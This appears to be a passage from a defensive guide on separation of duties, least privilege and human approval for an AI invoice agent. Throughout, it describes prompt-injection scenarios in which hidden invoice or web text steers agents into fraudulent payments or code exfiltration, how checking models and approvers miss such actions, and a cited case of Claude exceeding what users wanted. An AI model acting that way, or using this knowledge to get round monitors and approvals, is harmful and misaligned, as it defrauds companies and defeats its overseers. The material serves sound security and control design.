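An agent can cause a wrong payment without internet access, and it may be able to do so with only the permissions its task requires. Suppose the fictional company expands the agent's task to include adding new suppliers to the master file and approving their first invoices. Both permissions would pass the removal test, because the task fails if either is removed. But an agent with both can add a supplier that doesn't exist and approve its invoice.

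Least privilege limits an agent to the permissions its task requires, but permissions that are each necessary can still be dangerous in combination. Separation of duties addresses this by dividing a process so that no person or program can complete a risky transaction alone.

### Four powers and six pairs

Four powers matter most in invoice processing: creating a supplier (which includes entering its first bank account), changing an existing supplier's bank details, approving an invoice, and releasing a payment. A pair of these allows a complete fraud if whoever holds both can get money into an account of their choice even when everyone else does their job properly. Doing the job properly here means that the ERP system pays only approved invoices, approvers confirm that the company owes the money, and the employee who releases payments checks that a colleague has confirmed any changed account.

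| Pair | Complete fraud? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Create supplier + approve invoice | Yes | The holder invents a supplier and approves its bill. Calling the supplier doesn't help, because the fraudster answers. |
| Change bank details + release payment | Yes | The holder puts a new account on a real supplier's record and releases the next genuine payment to it. |
| Change bank details + approve invoice | Only if the releasing employee skips the check | The changed account has no confirmation. |
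| Approve invoice + release payment | Only with a dishonest supplier | The money can go only to an account already on file. |
| Create supplier + release payment | No | Nobody approves the invented supplier's bill. |
| Create supplier + change bank details | No | Somebody else would have to approve a false bill or miss a changed account. |

Any three of the four powers include at least one pair marked "yes", so the company needs at least two holders. A business with only two people in finance could give one both powers over supplier records and the other both approval and release. The main remaining risk would be a secret deal between the second person and a supplier.

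The table assumes that colleagues check carefully. If the employee who releases a payment looks only at names and amounts, the power to change bank details alone is enough to divert a genuine one. The invoice agent in the base design holds none of the four powers.

### Where the rule comes from

NIST's catalogue of security controls lists separation of duties as AC-5, next to least privilege at AC-6. According to Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, an organisation has to document which duties need separating and then define access rights that support the separation. NIST's explanation, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, adds that violations can span several systems. The company therefore has to check permissions in the ERP system and on the bank's website together. Somebody who can approve invoices in one and release payments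 in the other has a risky combination of permissions that can't be seen by checking either system alone.

NIST also wants the people who administer access to have no control over audits. At the company, the employee who writes the agent's policy shouldn't be able to edit the agent's logs.

The stated aim of AC-5 is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". Two dishonest employees have to find and trust each other before they can collude, but hidden text in an invoice can fool two agents that both read it and run on the same model. As an illustration, suppose each agent misses 5% of false invoices. Both miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but 5% if they miss the same invoices. Dividing duties between agents therefore protects less than dividing them between people, although using different models and different source records should help.

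Accountants reach the same rule through financial reporting and call it segregation of duties. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting every year. It doesn't list the controls they need, and many companies use a framework from COSO, a committee of five American accounting and auditing bodies. *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Uniqus, includes segregation of duties among the areas that companies should reassess because of AI.

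In February 2026, COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes such guidance from COSO's authoritative frameworks, so it explains how to apply existing rules and doesn't replace them. The guidance keeps the usual separation of duties in ERP systems and adds that whoever can change an AI system's settings shouldn't also approve or review its output. A clerk who checks the invoice agent's drafts should therefore be unable to loosen the agent's policy check.

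COSO also defines when a company relies on AI for financial reporting. If AI matches entries to documents and a manager approves the posting from the AI's output alone, the company relies on it. It must then keep evidence such as the prompt, configuration, model version and how it resolved exceptions. If an employee repeats the match on all items or a sample, the company doesn't rely on the AI in this sense, and less evidence may be enough. A budget manager who approves the paper invoice based on the words "quantities agree" in the draft relies on the agent, even though a person made the decision.

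FINOS's *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, written for financial services, recommends enforcing separation through the agents' permissions, so that no single agent can complete a high-risk process. This is stronger than a written procedure because the ERP system rejects any step that an agent's account isn't permitted to perform.

### The procurement agent, step by step

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners' hypothetical procurement agent, which wrote to suppliers and also approved payments, broke this rule from the start. The fraud took six steps, and the company could have limited the damage at each:

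| What happens | Limit that was missing |
|---|---|
| The company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts | A permission table for the task, with payment approval held by somebody else |
| The company reviews the permissions only at launch | Access that expires, and a fresh check on every request |
| Other agents come to trust whatever the procurement agent produces | A check by each receiving agent's own harness |
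| An attacker compromises a minor tool and inherits the agent's access | A separate account for each tool, with only the access that tool needs |
| The attacker's requests make the agent change contracts and approve payments | Fixed rules on contracts and payees, and a person who releases payments |
| The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection | Log entries that link each action to the request behind it |

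Better logs would only have shortened the fraud. Checking permissions on every request would have achieved little by itself, because an agent with a standing right to approve payments passes every check. The most useful limit is the one in the first row. If a person had held the right to approve payments, the attacker could still have sent misleading emails through the agent, but would have had to deceive that person too.

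The agencies invented this case to show how weaknesses combine, so it is no guide to how often such attacks happen or succeed.

### A reading agent and an acting agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest building separation of duties into agents' roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". The invoice company could extend the split already described for scans to whole emails. A reading agent would handle the email, and an acting agent with the ERP system's tools would receive only the completed form. Hidden text would then reach only the reading agent, which has no tools worth misusing.

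This protection disappears if the acting agent trusts whatever it receives. Suppose the form has a field for remarks, and hidden text gets the reading agent to write there that finance has confirmed a new account and the record needs updating. Because this message comes from inside the company, it looks more reliable to the acting agent than a stranger's email, and the attacker may be better off than with a single agent.

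Claude Code faces this problem when it passes work to a sub-agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the main agent's instruction replaces the user's request inside the sub-agent, so any task looks authorised there. A separate checking model therefore reviews the task before the handoff. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results come back, since the sub-agent may have read malicious text while working. If this second review finds a problem, the software adds a warning but still delivers the results. That may suit coding, where discarding the results could waste hours of work. An invoice takes only a minute to process again, so the company should discard the form and send the message to a clerk.

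The form should have no field for remarks, and ordinary code should check the format of every value. A false total in the right format will still pass this check, so the company's limit on the amount has to apply here too.

In the base design, one agent does both jobs, which is acceptable because the most it can do is save a draft. If the company later let an agent take a more consequential action, it would be worth splitting the jobs between two agents.

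### Permissions that combine across agents

Dividing work among agents also creates new links between them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to screen these links before deployment. One agent may influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The paper treats every messaging link as two-way, even when one agent only delegates work to the other, because the reply can contain injected text.

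An agent's effective autonomy then includes its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others:

effective autonomy(U) = actions(U) ∪ actions of all agents reachable from U

By this measure, an invoice agent counts as able to change bank details if it can message an agent with access to supplier records. The measure is deliberately cautious, because the second agent might refuse every request to make such a change.

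Parisel looks for two dangerous patterns in approvals. In "authorization composition", an agent that approves access can influence the agent that receives it. In "decision manipulation", an agent that makes a request can influence the agent that decides on it. The company would create this second pattern if it added an approving agent that read the invoice agent's drafts and relied on their contents. The method also flags linked agents whose combined access spans areas that the company wants to keep separate.

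To leave out minor links, Parisel measures how far apart two resources are in the company's structure:

distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both resources, and sensitivity ranges from 1 to 2. A link counts only if the agents' actions span at least the threshold distance the company chooses. In Parisel's example, sensitive resources in finance and engineering are 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.219 apart, which equals the threshold. Two resources in the same finance unit are only 1.75 × 1/128 ≈ 0.014 apart.

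This measure is poorly suited to invoice fraud, because the supplier master file and the payment run are both in finance. In the example, the method counts a requesting agent's influence over a deciding agent only because the deciding agent can also read a deployment policy in engineering. Without that unrelated permission, the distance falls to about 0.055 and the method drops the link, even though the same agent still decides the same request.

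For agents that affect payments, the company should set the threshold to zero, so that every link counts. The published example is constructed and doesn't show how many false alarms a real company would get. With two or three agents, an employee can simply list what each agent writes and who reads it, then compare the combined powers with the table of pairs.

### What the approver has to see

A person who approves a payment is a useful second holder only if she can tell what she is approving. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, and not merely the name of a familiar service. "Allow the invoice agent to use the ERP system?" fails that test. For the paper invoice, the employee who releases payments could see this:

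| Detail | What the screen shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The stationery supplier | Supplier master file |
| Account | The account number and the date a colleague confirmed it | Supplier master file |
| Amount | $840, and the $840 that the order and goods received support | ERP system |
| What changed | "New account since last payment, not confirmed" | Fixed code that compares the two payments |

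The last row matters most, because few people would notice a changed account number without comparing it to the old one.

The information a human approver uses to judge a request should not come from the agent. An agent that describes its own request can also argue for it, and a manipulated agent may argue well. Anthropic gives its checking model the same protection by removing the agent's messages from what the model reads, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

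The agent shouldn't decide when to ask for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the system's designers or operators should make that decision. If the agent decided, hidden text in an invoice could cause it to treat a changed bank account as routine and not ask for approval.

### Confirming new bank details by phone

The approver's screen can show that a bank account is new, but not whether it belongs to the supplier. Somebody has to ask the supplier. An email reply proves little, because a criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can send one. Calling the phone number in the request is no more reliable, since whoever wrote the request also chose the number.

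The company should therefore call a number that it recorded before the request arrived. For the fictional company, the procedure could be:

1. An employee takes the supplier's number from an earlier version of the master file, never from the email or invoice.
2. She calls and asks the supplier to read out the new account number. If she read it out herself, a busy person might just say yes.
3. A different employee enters the account, and the ERP system records both names.
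4. The ERP system holds payments to the new account until both steps are complete.

An attacker might change a supplier's phone number first and ask for payments to go to a new bank account a month later. Changes to contact details therefore need the same confirmation through the old number as changes to bank details. A new supplier has no old number, so the buyer can use one from a public company register or from earlier dealings in person.

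Calling a known number, rather than relying on an incoming call, also protects the company against a fraudster who phones with a cloned voice. In the Rimasauskas case, a call to the real manufacturer's known number would probably have exposed the false accounts, unless an insider had answered.

The agent should have no part in confirming new or changed accounts by phone. It must not make the call, supply the number or fill in the field that records the confirmation. At five such accounts a month (an illustrative figure), the calls might take an hour or two.

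### How approval decays

People give five calls a month much more attention than 100 drafts a day. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, which has traditionally asked developers for permission before running commands. Anthropic initially reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of whether people read permission prompts than a high approval rate, because most of the approved commands were probably safe. During a coding session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

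Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. People caught only six commands that the checker missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second approver who approves commands without checking them adds almost no protection, even if duties are separated on paper.

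Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic checker the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't hurt them or their employer, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. In an earlier test, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

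The 13.6% figure shouldn't be applied to finance. A permission prompt interrupts a developer doing other work, while checking invoices is a finance clerk's job. A payee and an amount are also easier to judge than a computer command, and the clerk is accountable for money that leaves the company.

The decline over a session is more likely to apply to invoice approval, because people in any job find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears. At 100 drafts a day, one clerk would review more than 50 before the afternoon, and nearly all of them would be correct. The size of the decline could still be quite different in finance.

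Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Part of this gap must come from taste, since developers can reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. But the gap also fits the idea that people think harder about a few substantial decisions than about many small ones. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* likewise recommends matching the amount of human review and approval to the risk of each use.

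The weekly payment run is a good place to apply this. It covers about 460 invoices, too many for anyone to compare the account numbers attentively. Fixed code can compare them and list the one or two new or changed accounts on a separate page, which the finance employee has to clear before she can release anything. Budget managers can divide the ordinary approvals among themselves so that each sees only a few a day.

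The company can also measure its own approvers, much as Anthropic measured the testers. It could add ten false drafts a month to the clerk's queue, each with a hidden mark that makes the ERP system refuse to pay it. The clerk would know that tests exist but not which drafts they are. Ten drafts are too few to judge a single month, but 120 over a year would show roughly how often she misses a false bill and whether she misses more late in the day. The tests would also make false drafts more common, which gives her a better reason to keep checking.

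## How to justify a broader permission

A clerk who checks 100 drafts a day and rarely finds an error will eventually suggest that the agent skip her review. Other employees will also want the agent to do more, and some of their ideas will be good. The company needs a way to judge these requests that doesn't favour whoever asks most often.

A justification is a written case for one permission beyond the minimum. It has seven parts:

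1. Need: the task that the agent can't complete without the access.
2. Narrower forms: what the company tried first, and why it wasn't enough.
3. Worst completed effect: the agent's maximum completed effect with the new access.
4. Limit: the enforced control that contains this effect.
5. Owner: the person who accepts the remaining risk.
6. End date: the day the permission lapses unless the owner renews it.
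7. Early end: the events that withdraw it sooner.

OpenAI recommends a similar "expansion gate". Before a company expands an agent's reach, it should document how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval.

Many requests fail on the first part. The permission table already covers every step in the task statement, so the requester has to show either that the table is missing something or that the company should give the agent a larger task. Convenience is not enough to show either. Saving time can justify a larger task, but only if someone estimates the time saved and compares it with the risk.

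An error alone doesn't justify a broader permission. Suppose a supplier bills two orders on one invoice, and the policy check blocks the agent from reading the second order. A hurried administrator removes the limit of one order per run, the invoice goes through, and nobody restores the limit. AWS warns that permissions pile up when companies never revoke such grants. The company could instead have an employee check that the invoice is genuine, then either let the agent read a second order from the same supplier or leave such invoices to a clerk.

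### Web search to check new suppliers

Suppose a buyer asks to let the agent search the web to check whether a new supplier is genuine. This is a reasonable new task, because criminals invent suppliers. But the agent reads strangers' invoices and the company's prices, and web search would give it a way to send data out. An egress allowlist can't prevent this because the search has to reach pages that nobody has listed.

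The buyer mostly wants facts from a public company register, such as the supplier's registered name, address and date of registration. A fixed program can send the registration number to the register and save the answers in the ERP system, so the agent needs no new permission. The look-up wouldn't catch every fraud. Rimasauskas did register his company, under the manufacturer's name, and its address in Latvia would have been the clue. The program should therefore show the full entry to the employee who creates the supplier's record.

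Some checks need the open web, such as a search for news about past fraud. The company could give these checks to a separate agent that can browse but has no access to company data. That agent would receive the supplier's name and registration number and write a report for the employee. The invoice agent should never read the report, because a forger's web page may have influenced it. The searches would still reveal which suppliers the company is considering, but this rarely matters for stationery suppliers.

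With at most five new suppliers a month (an illustrative figure), an employee could do these searches herself in under an hour. The company should therefore refuse the request, build the look-up and postpone the second agent.

### Write access to bank details

The employee who maintains the supplier master file asks for the agent to be allowed to enter bank account changes, because she types the numbers herself. If there are five changes a month, each takes five minutes, and her time costs $50 an hour (illustrative figures), the agent would save about $250 a year.

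The worst misuse would put a false bank account on a large supplier's record, misdirecting every payment until somebody notices. In 2025, the average reported loss per complaint of business email compromise was about $123,000. At that loss, the permission would save more money than it loses only if misuse happened less often than about once every 500 years.

It is also hard to find a limit that contains the effect. A cap of one change a day would not stop a thief, who needs only one. A waiting period before the first payment helps only if somebody uses it to phone the supplier, and then a person is making the decision anyway. The company should refuse the permission, no matter who offers to accept the risk.

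The agent can still propose a change. Its tool would flag the email as a request to change bank details, and fixed code would copy the account number into a separate record that the payment run can't read. After the usual confirmation by phone, the employee would type in the account number that the supplier had read out. The ERP system would compare the two numbers only after she had entered hers, and it would stop the change if they differed. This saves her almost no typing, but it catches typing errors as well as forged requests. The agent alone could do no more than fill her queue with false requests.

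### Payments under $1,000 without approval

The head of accounts payable asks that small invoices matching their purchase orders go straight to payment, without anyone approving, posting or releasing them by hand.

The agent doesn't need a payment tool for this, because fixed code in the ERP system can post and pay any draft that meets set conditions. But the agent would still gain authority over payments, since its draft could trigger a payment without a person approving it. The written case must therefore cover that authority, even though the agent's list of permissions stays the same.

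OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and gives payment thresholds as an example. The ERP system should therefore enforce all of these conditions itself:

- The bill is under $1,000 and matches the order and the goods received, after subtracting quantities already billed.
- A colleague has confirmed the supplier's account, and it hasn't changed in the past 60 days.
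- No supplier receives more than $2,000 a week this way, so nobody can split a $5,000 bill into six small ones.
- These payments total no more than $20,000 a day.
- Each payment waits overnight before it goes to the bank, and a finance employee can cancel it until then.
- A clerk checks a random 5% of the payments afterwards.

The ERP system would make these payments daily instead of in the weekly run. They average $18,000 per working day ($360,000 ÷ 20), so the cap leaves little room, and some bills will wait an extra day when volume is high. A higher cap would avoid that but increase the possible loss on all other days.

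### The break-even calculation

The figures here are illustrative. If a person now spends two minutes on each of the 1,200 monthly payments, the broader permission would save the company 40 hours a month, or $24,000 a year at $50 an hour.

For the loss, suppose that misuse runs for three days and that every condition fails except the limit on each bill. The agent handles 100 invoices a day, so a thief could take close to 3 × 100 × $1,000 = $300,000. If the daily cap also holds, he can take 3 × $20,000 = $60,000. The permission breaks even when

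incidents per year = yearly saving ÷ loss per incident

| | Without a daily cap | With a $20,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Loss in three days | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Break-even rate | 0.08 incidents a year | 0.4 incidents a year |
| The same rate in years | One in 12.5 years | One in 2.5 years |

With the cap, the company can tolerate five times as many incidents before the permission loses money.

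The estimated saving is probably too high. If 10% of the small bills have no purchase order or don't match, the saving falls to $21,600. The clerk's random checks cost another $1,200 a year. An agent that gets one bill in 1,000 wrong would cause about 14 wrong payments a year, worth up to $4,300 if the company recovered none of them. The company also has to build and test the conditions, and keep the extra evidence that COSO's guidance recommends once a company relies on AI in its accounts.

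The loss estimate, by contrast, is deliberately pessimistic. As long as the condition on bank accounts holds, money can go only to suppliers already on file, and an honest supplier will return an overpayment. People already miss some false bills, so only additional incidents count against the permission.

The three days are a guess too. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. At $20,000 per working day, 67 days (about 48 working days) would cost about $960,000. A loss that large is unlikely here, because a thief who used up the cap every day would hold up genuine payments, and suppliers would soon complain.

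A patient thief could go undetected for longer. If he got one false $900 bill paid each working day, the clerk's random checks would take an average of 20 working days to reach one, and by then he would have $18,000. This assumes that the clerk recognises a false bill when she sees it.

### Why the incident rate is the weak input

The company can estimate minutes and wages fairly well, but nobody has a good figure for how often an invoice agent causes a fraudulent payment. Teleport, which sells access controls for AI agents, reported in its 2026 survey that the incident rate was 76% at organisations with over-privileged AI and 17% at those that enforced least privilege. Organisations that are careful about permissions are probably careful in other ways, so permissions may explain only part of the gap. Neither percentage can be converted into a number of fraudulent payments per year.

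Prompt injection benchmarks measure successes per attempt, so the company would also need to know how many attempts to expect. Suppose it receives 100 malicious invoices a year. Success rates of 0.1% and 1% are both plausible. At 0.1%, the company should expect 0.1 incidents a year, and under the cap the permission saves more money than it loses, but at 1% it should expect one incident a year, and the permission loses money overall.

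The company's own experience builds up too slowly to help. After t years without an incident, the company can be 95% confident only that the true incident rate is below about 3/t a year. It would need seven and a half years without an incident to show that the rate is below 0.4 a year, and by then it would have replaced the model several times.

The decision should therefore depend mainly on the possible loss, which the company can control. If it can't afford to lose $60,000, it should lower the cap.

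### Advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The base design already stretches that advice, and automatic payments stretch it further. The agencies also want a person to approve any high-impact action beforehand. A single payment of $300 has little impact, but $20,000 a day is harder to call low-risk.

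The Government of Canada gives its departments a more precise test. A person should confirm any agent action that spends money or approves something, unless the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible". A payment that has reached the bank isn't trivially reversible, since even the FBI can freeze only part of the stolen money it pursues. The overnight wait makes a payment easy to reverse until morning, but this helps only if the finance employee checks the list before then.

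A company that followed the six agencies literally would refuse this request. The advice is meant to apply until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, and it puts reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. That is a sensible default for an organisation that can't say what its agent's worst effect would be. The invoice company can say, and it has a cap that holds whatever the model does. If it can afford the loss, granting the request under all six conditions is defensible. The written case could look like this:

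| Part | Answer (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Need | A new task: payment of matching bills under $1,000 without a person |
| Narrower forms | Approval in batches, which saved 10 of the 40 hours; no payment tool for the agent |
| Worst completed effect | $60,000 in false payments over three days |
| Limit | The daily cap, backed by the other five conditions |
| Owner | The finance director |
| End date | 90 days after the start |
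| Early end | A new model, a changed tool, a false bill among the payments, or the owner's departure |

Clinton says people with the authority to accept a risk should do so deliberately. The head of accounts payable has an interest in approving a broader permission because his team gains the saved hours, so the finance director should decide.

### Expansion in stages

The company doesn't have to risk $60,000 on the first day. Clinton's team at Anthropic usually starts with a small group of users, watches the logs and then expands access. The six agencies likewise recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them again after failures. For the small payments, the stages could be:

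| Stage | Payments without approval | Daily cap | Loss in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month trial | None; the ERP system marks the bills it would have paid | $0 | $0 |
| First 90 days | Up to $300, to 50 suppliers | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Next 90 days | Up to $1,000, to 200 suppliers | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| After that | Up to $1,000, to all suppliers | $20,000 | $60,000 |

During the trial, people still decide on every bill, and the company compares their decisions with the marks. If people stop none of about 1,200 marked bills, the error rate is probably below 0.25%.

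This result covers only honest mistakes. A month without problems is weak evidence that the agent can withstand attacks, so the company should send itself forged invoices before the first real payment. OpenAI also advises companies to practise their incident response before they give an agent broad autonomy. Here, that would mean stopping payments during a normal working day and timing how long it takes.

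### Expiry, review and revocation

When the 90 days are over, the ERP system should go back to sending small bills to people for approval unless the finance director has renewed the permission. That way, the permission ends even if everyone forgets about it. Before renewing it, she should review how many hours it actually saved and what the random checks found.

Permissions that the agent no longer uses need a separate search. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* combines frequent automated scans with periodic human reviews. According to AWS, scans alone produce findings that nobody acts on, and human reviews alone happen too rarely. A scan can find a permission that the agent hasn't used for months, but only a person will know that the agent needs it for the year-end accounts.

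AWS also advises companies to review high-risk agents more often than low-risk ones, record who signed off on each review, and send an alert as soon as anybody changes an agent's permissions. The invoice company might review the automatic payments every month and the agent's five basic permissions every quarter. The alert matters more than either review because, without it, a hurried administrator's change could stay in place for weeks.

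Some events should prompt a new review immediately. OpenAI's checklist includes new tools, data access, autonomy and execution environments, and the Government of Canada adds changes in law or policy. Neither list includes a new model, but Clinton's incident agent started asking for code changes after a model upgrade alone. When the invoice company changes models, it should return the agent to the trial stage until the new model has processed the test invoices, including the forged ones. It also needs a contract that bars the provider from replacing the model without notice.

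The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the ERP system could suspend automatic payments if they reach the daily cap three days in a row. It should also suspend them when the finance director leaves, until somebody else formally accepts the risk. Under Canada's guide, departments should pause, reassign or deactivate an employee's agents when that employee leaves.

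To end the permission in an emergency, the company has to stop the agent's runs, revoke its credentials and cancel the payments queued for the morning. Clinton advises planning switches that turn off single functions as well as one that turns off the whole agent. Accounts payable could then turn off automatic payments immediately while the agent keeps drafting. Staff would lose some time but no invoices, so they could more easily act on a suspicion.

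### Elastic least privilege

Written cases work for the invoice agent because requests are rare. A general assistant may need different access for every task, and nobody can write a case each time. Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege in October 2026 for agents of this kind. It works as follows:

- The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions.
- The owner sets an envelope, the most that the agent may hold without a change of policy. The agent can request anything in it.
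- A ceiling forbids certain permissions and combinations outright, such as the three properties that Meta's Rule of Two keeps apart.
- Every extra permission is a lease. In their example, reading lasts up to 60 minutes and writing up to 20.
- Each lease uses up a budget that refills over time. When the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all its extra permissions.

The cost per minute rises with the power of the extra permissions and with how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

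cost per minute = Σ (power × h) ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)

Power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The cost is 1.5 times the base if one of three forbidden properties is present, and three times the base if two are. The software always refuses a permission that would add the third. A property counts for the rest of the session, even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because what the agent read may still be in its memory.

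The agent can see these charges before it acts. In one example, a coding agent has to repair a failing build. It first leases only read access, adds write access six minutes later, and returns both when it has finished. This uses 93 units, whereas leasing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

In another example, hidden text tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gets leases to read eight private projects before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The software refuses to let it publish the code, because that would complete the forbidden combination. The software also groups the remaining 22 requests into one question for the owner, and withdraws all eight leases when the budget runs out. The ceiling prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read.

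Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the idea and haven't tested it on working agents. The main open question is whether agents would respond to the costs at all. The guarantee is also limited. The budget restricts how much access an agent holds and for how long, but a disclosure takes only seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want the ceiling to ban any power whose misuse can't be undone, or each use of that power to need approval. For the invoice company, the ban should cover write access to bank details. Automatic payments meet the rule only as long as somebody can cancel them during the overnight wait.

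The invoice agent uses the same five permissions in every run, so it would gain little from the rest of the system, but the company can borrow the procedure for frequent requests. If an agent keeps leasing the same permission, the software suggests adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides whether to do so. Parkinson and colleagues point out that frequent use shows the agent needs the permission but doesn't show that it is safe for the agent to hold it permanently.

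The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents must never modify their own privileges. An agent that leases a permission from its envelope isn't doing so, because the owner set the envelope and separate software enforces it. The rule should also cover written justifications for broader permissions. The invoice agent can report that the policy check refused a call, but it shouldn't write the argument for changing the policy, just as it shouldn't describe its own requests to an approver.

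### Do strict limits push employees to unapproved tools?

Clinton argues that when security teams say no to agents, employees adopt them anyway. The company then has no record of what these agents do and usually no way to turn them off. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. Neither gives figures, and both have an interest in selling agents, but the warning is believable. A clerk who is tired of typing could let a browser agent work in the ERP system under her own login, with all her access.

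The company could make the approved route faster. Clinton says people avoid security teams because the official path is slow, and he suggests looking for conditions that would make a request acceptable. Each of the three employees got something useful: a register look-up, a safer way to handle account changes, and automatic payments that start small. If they had waited three months for a decision, they might have found their own solutions. Promising to answer within five working days would take the company little effort.

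The objection is much weaker as a reason to grant a dangerous permission. The employee who maintains the master file might be annoyed at still having to type five account numbers a month, but her annoyance doesn't make it safer for the agent to change them. The company can also make workarounds harder by requiring a second person for every account change. If she then let an unapproved agent use her login, it still couldn't complete a change alone.
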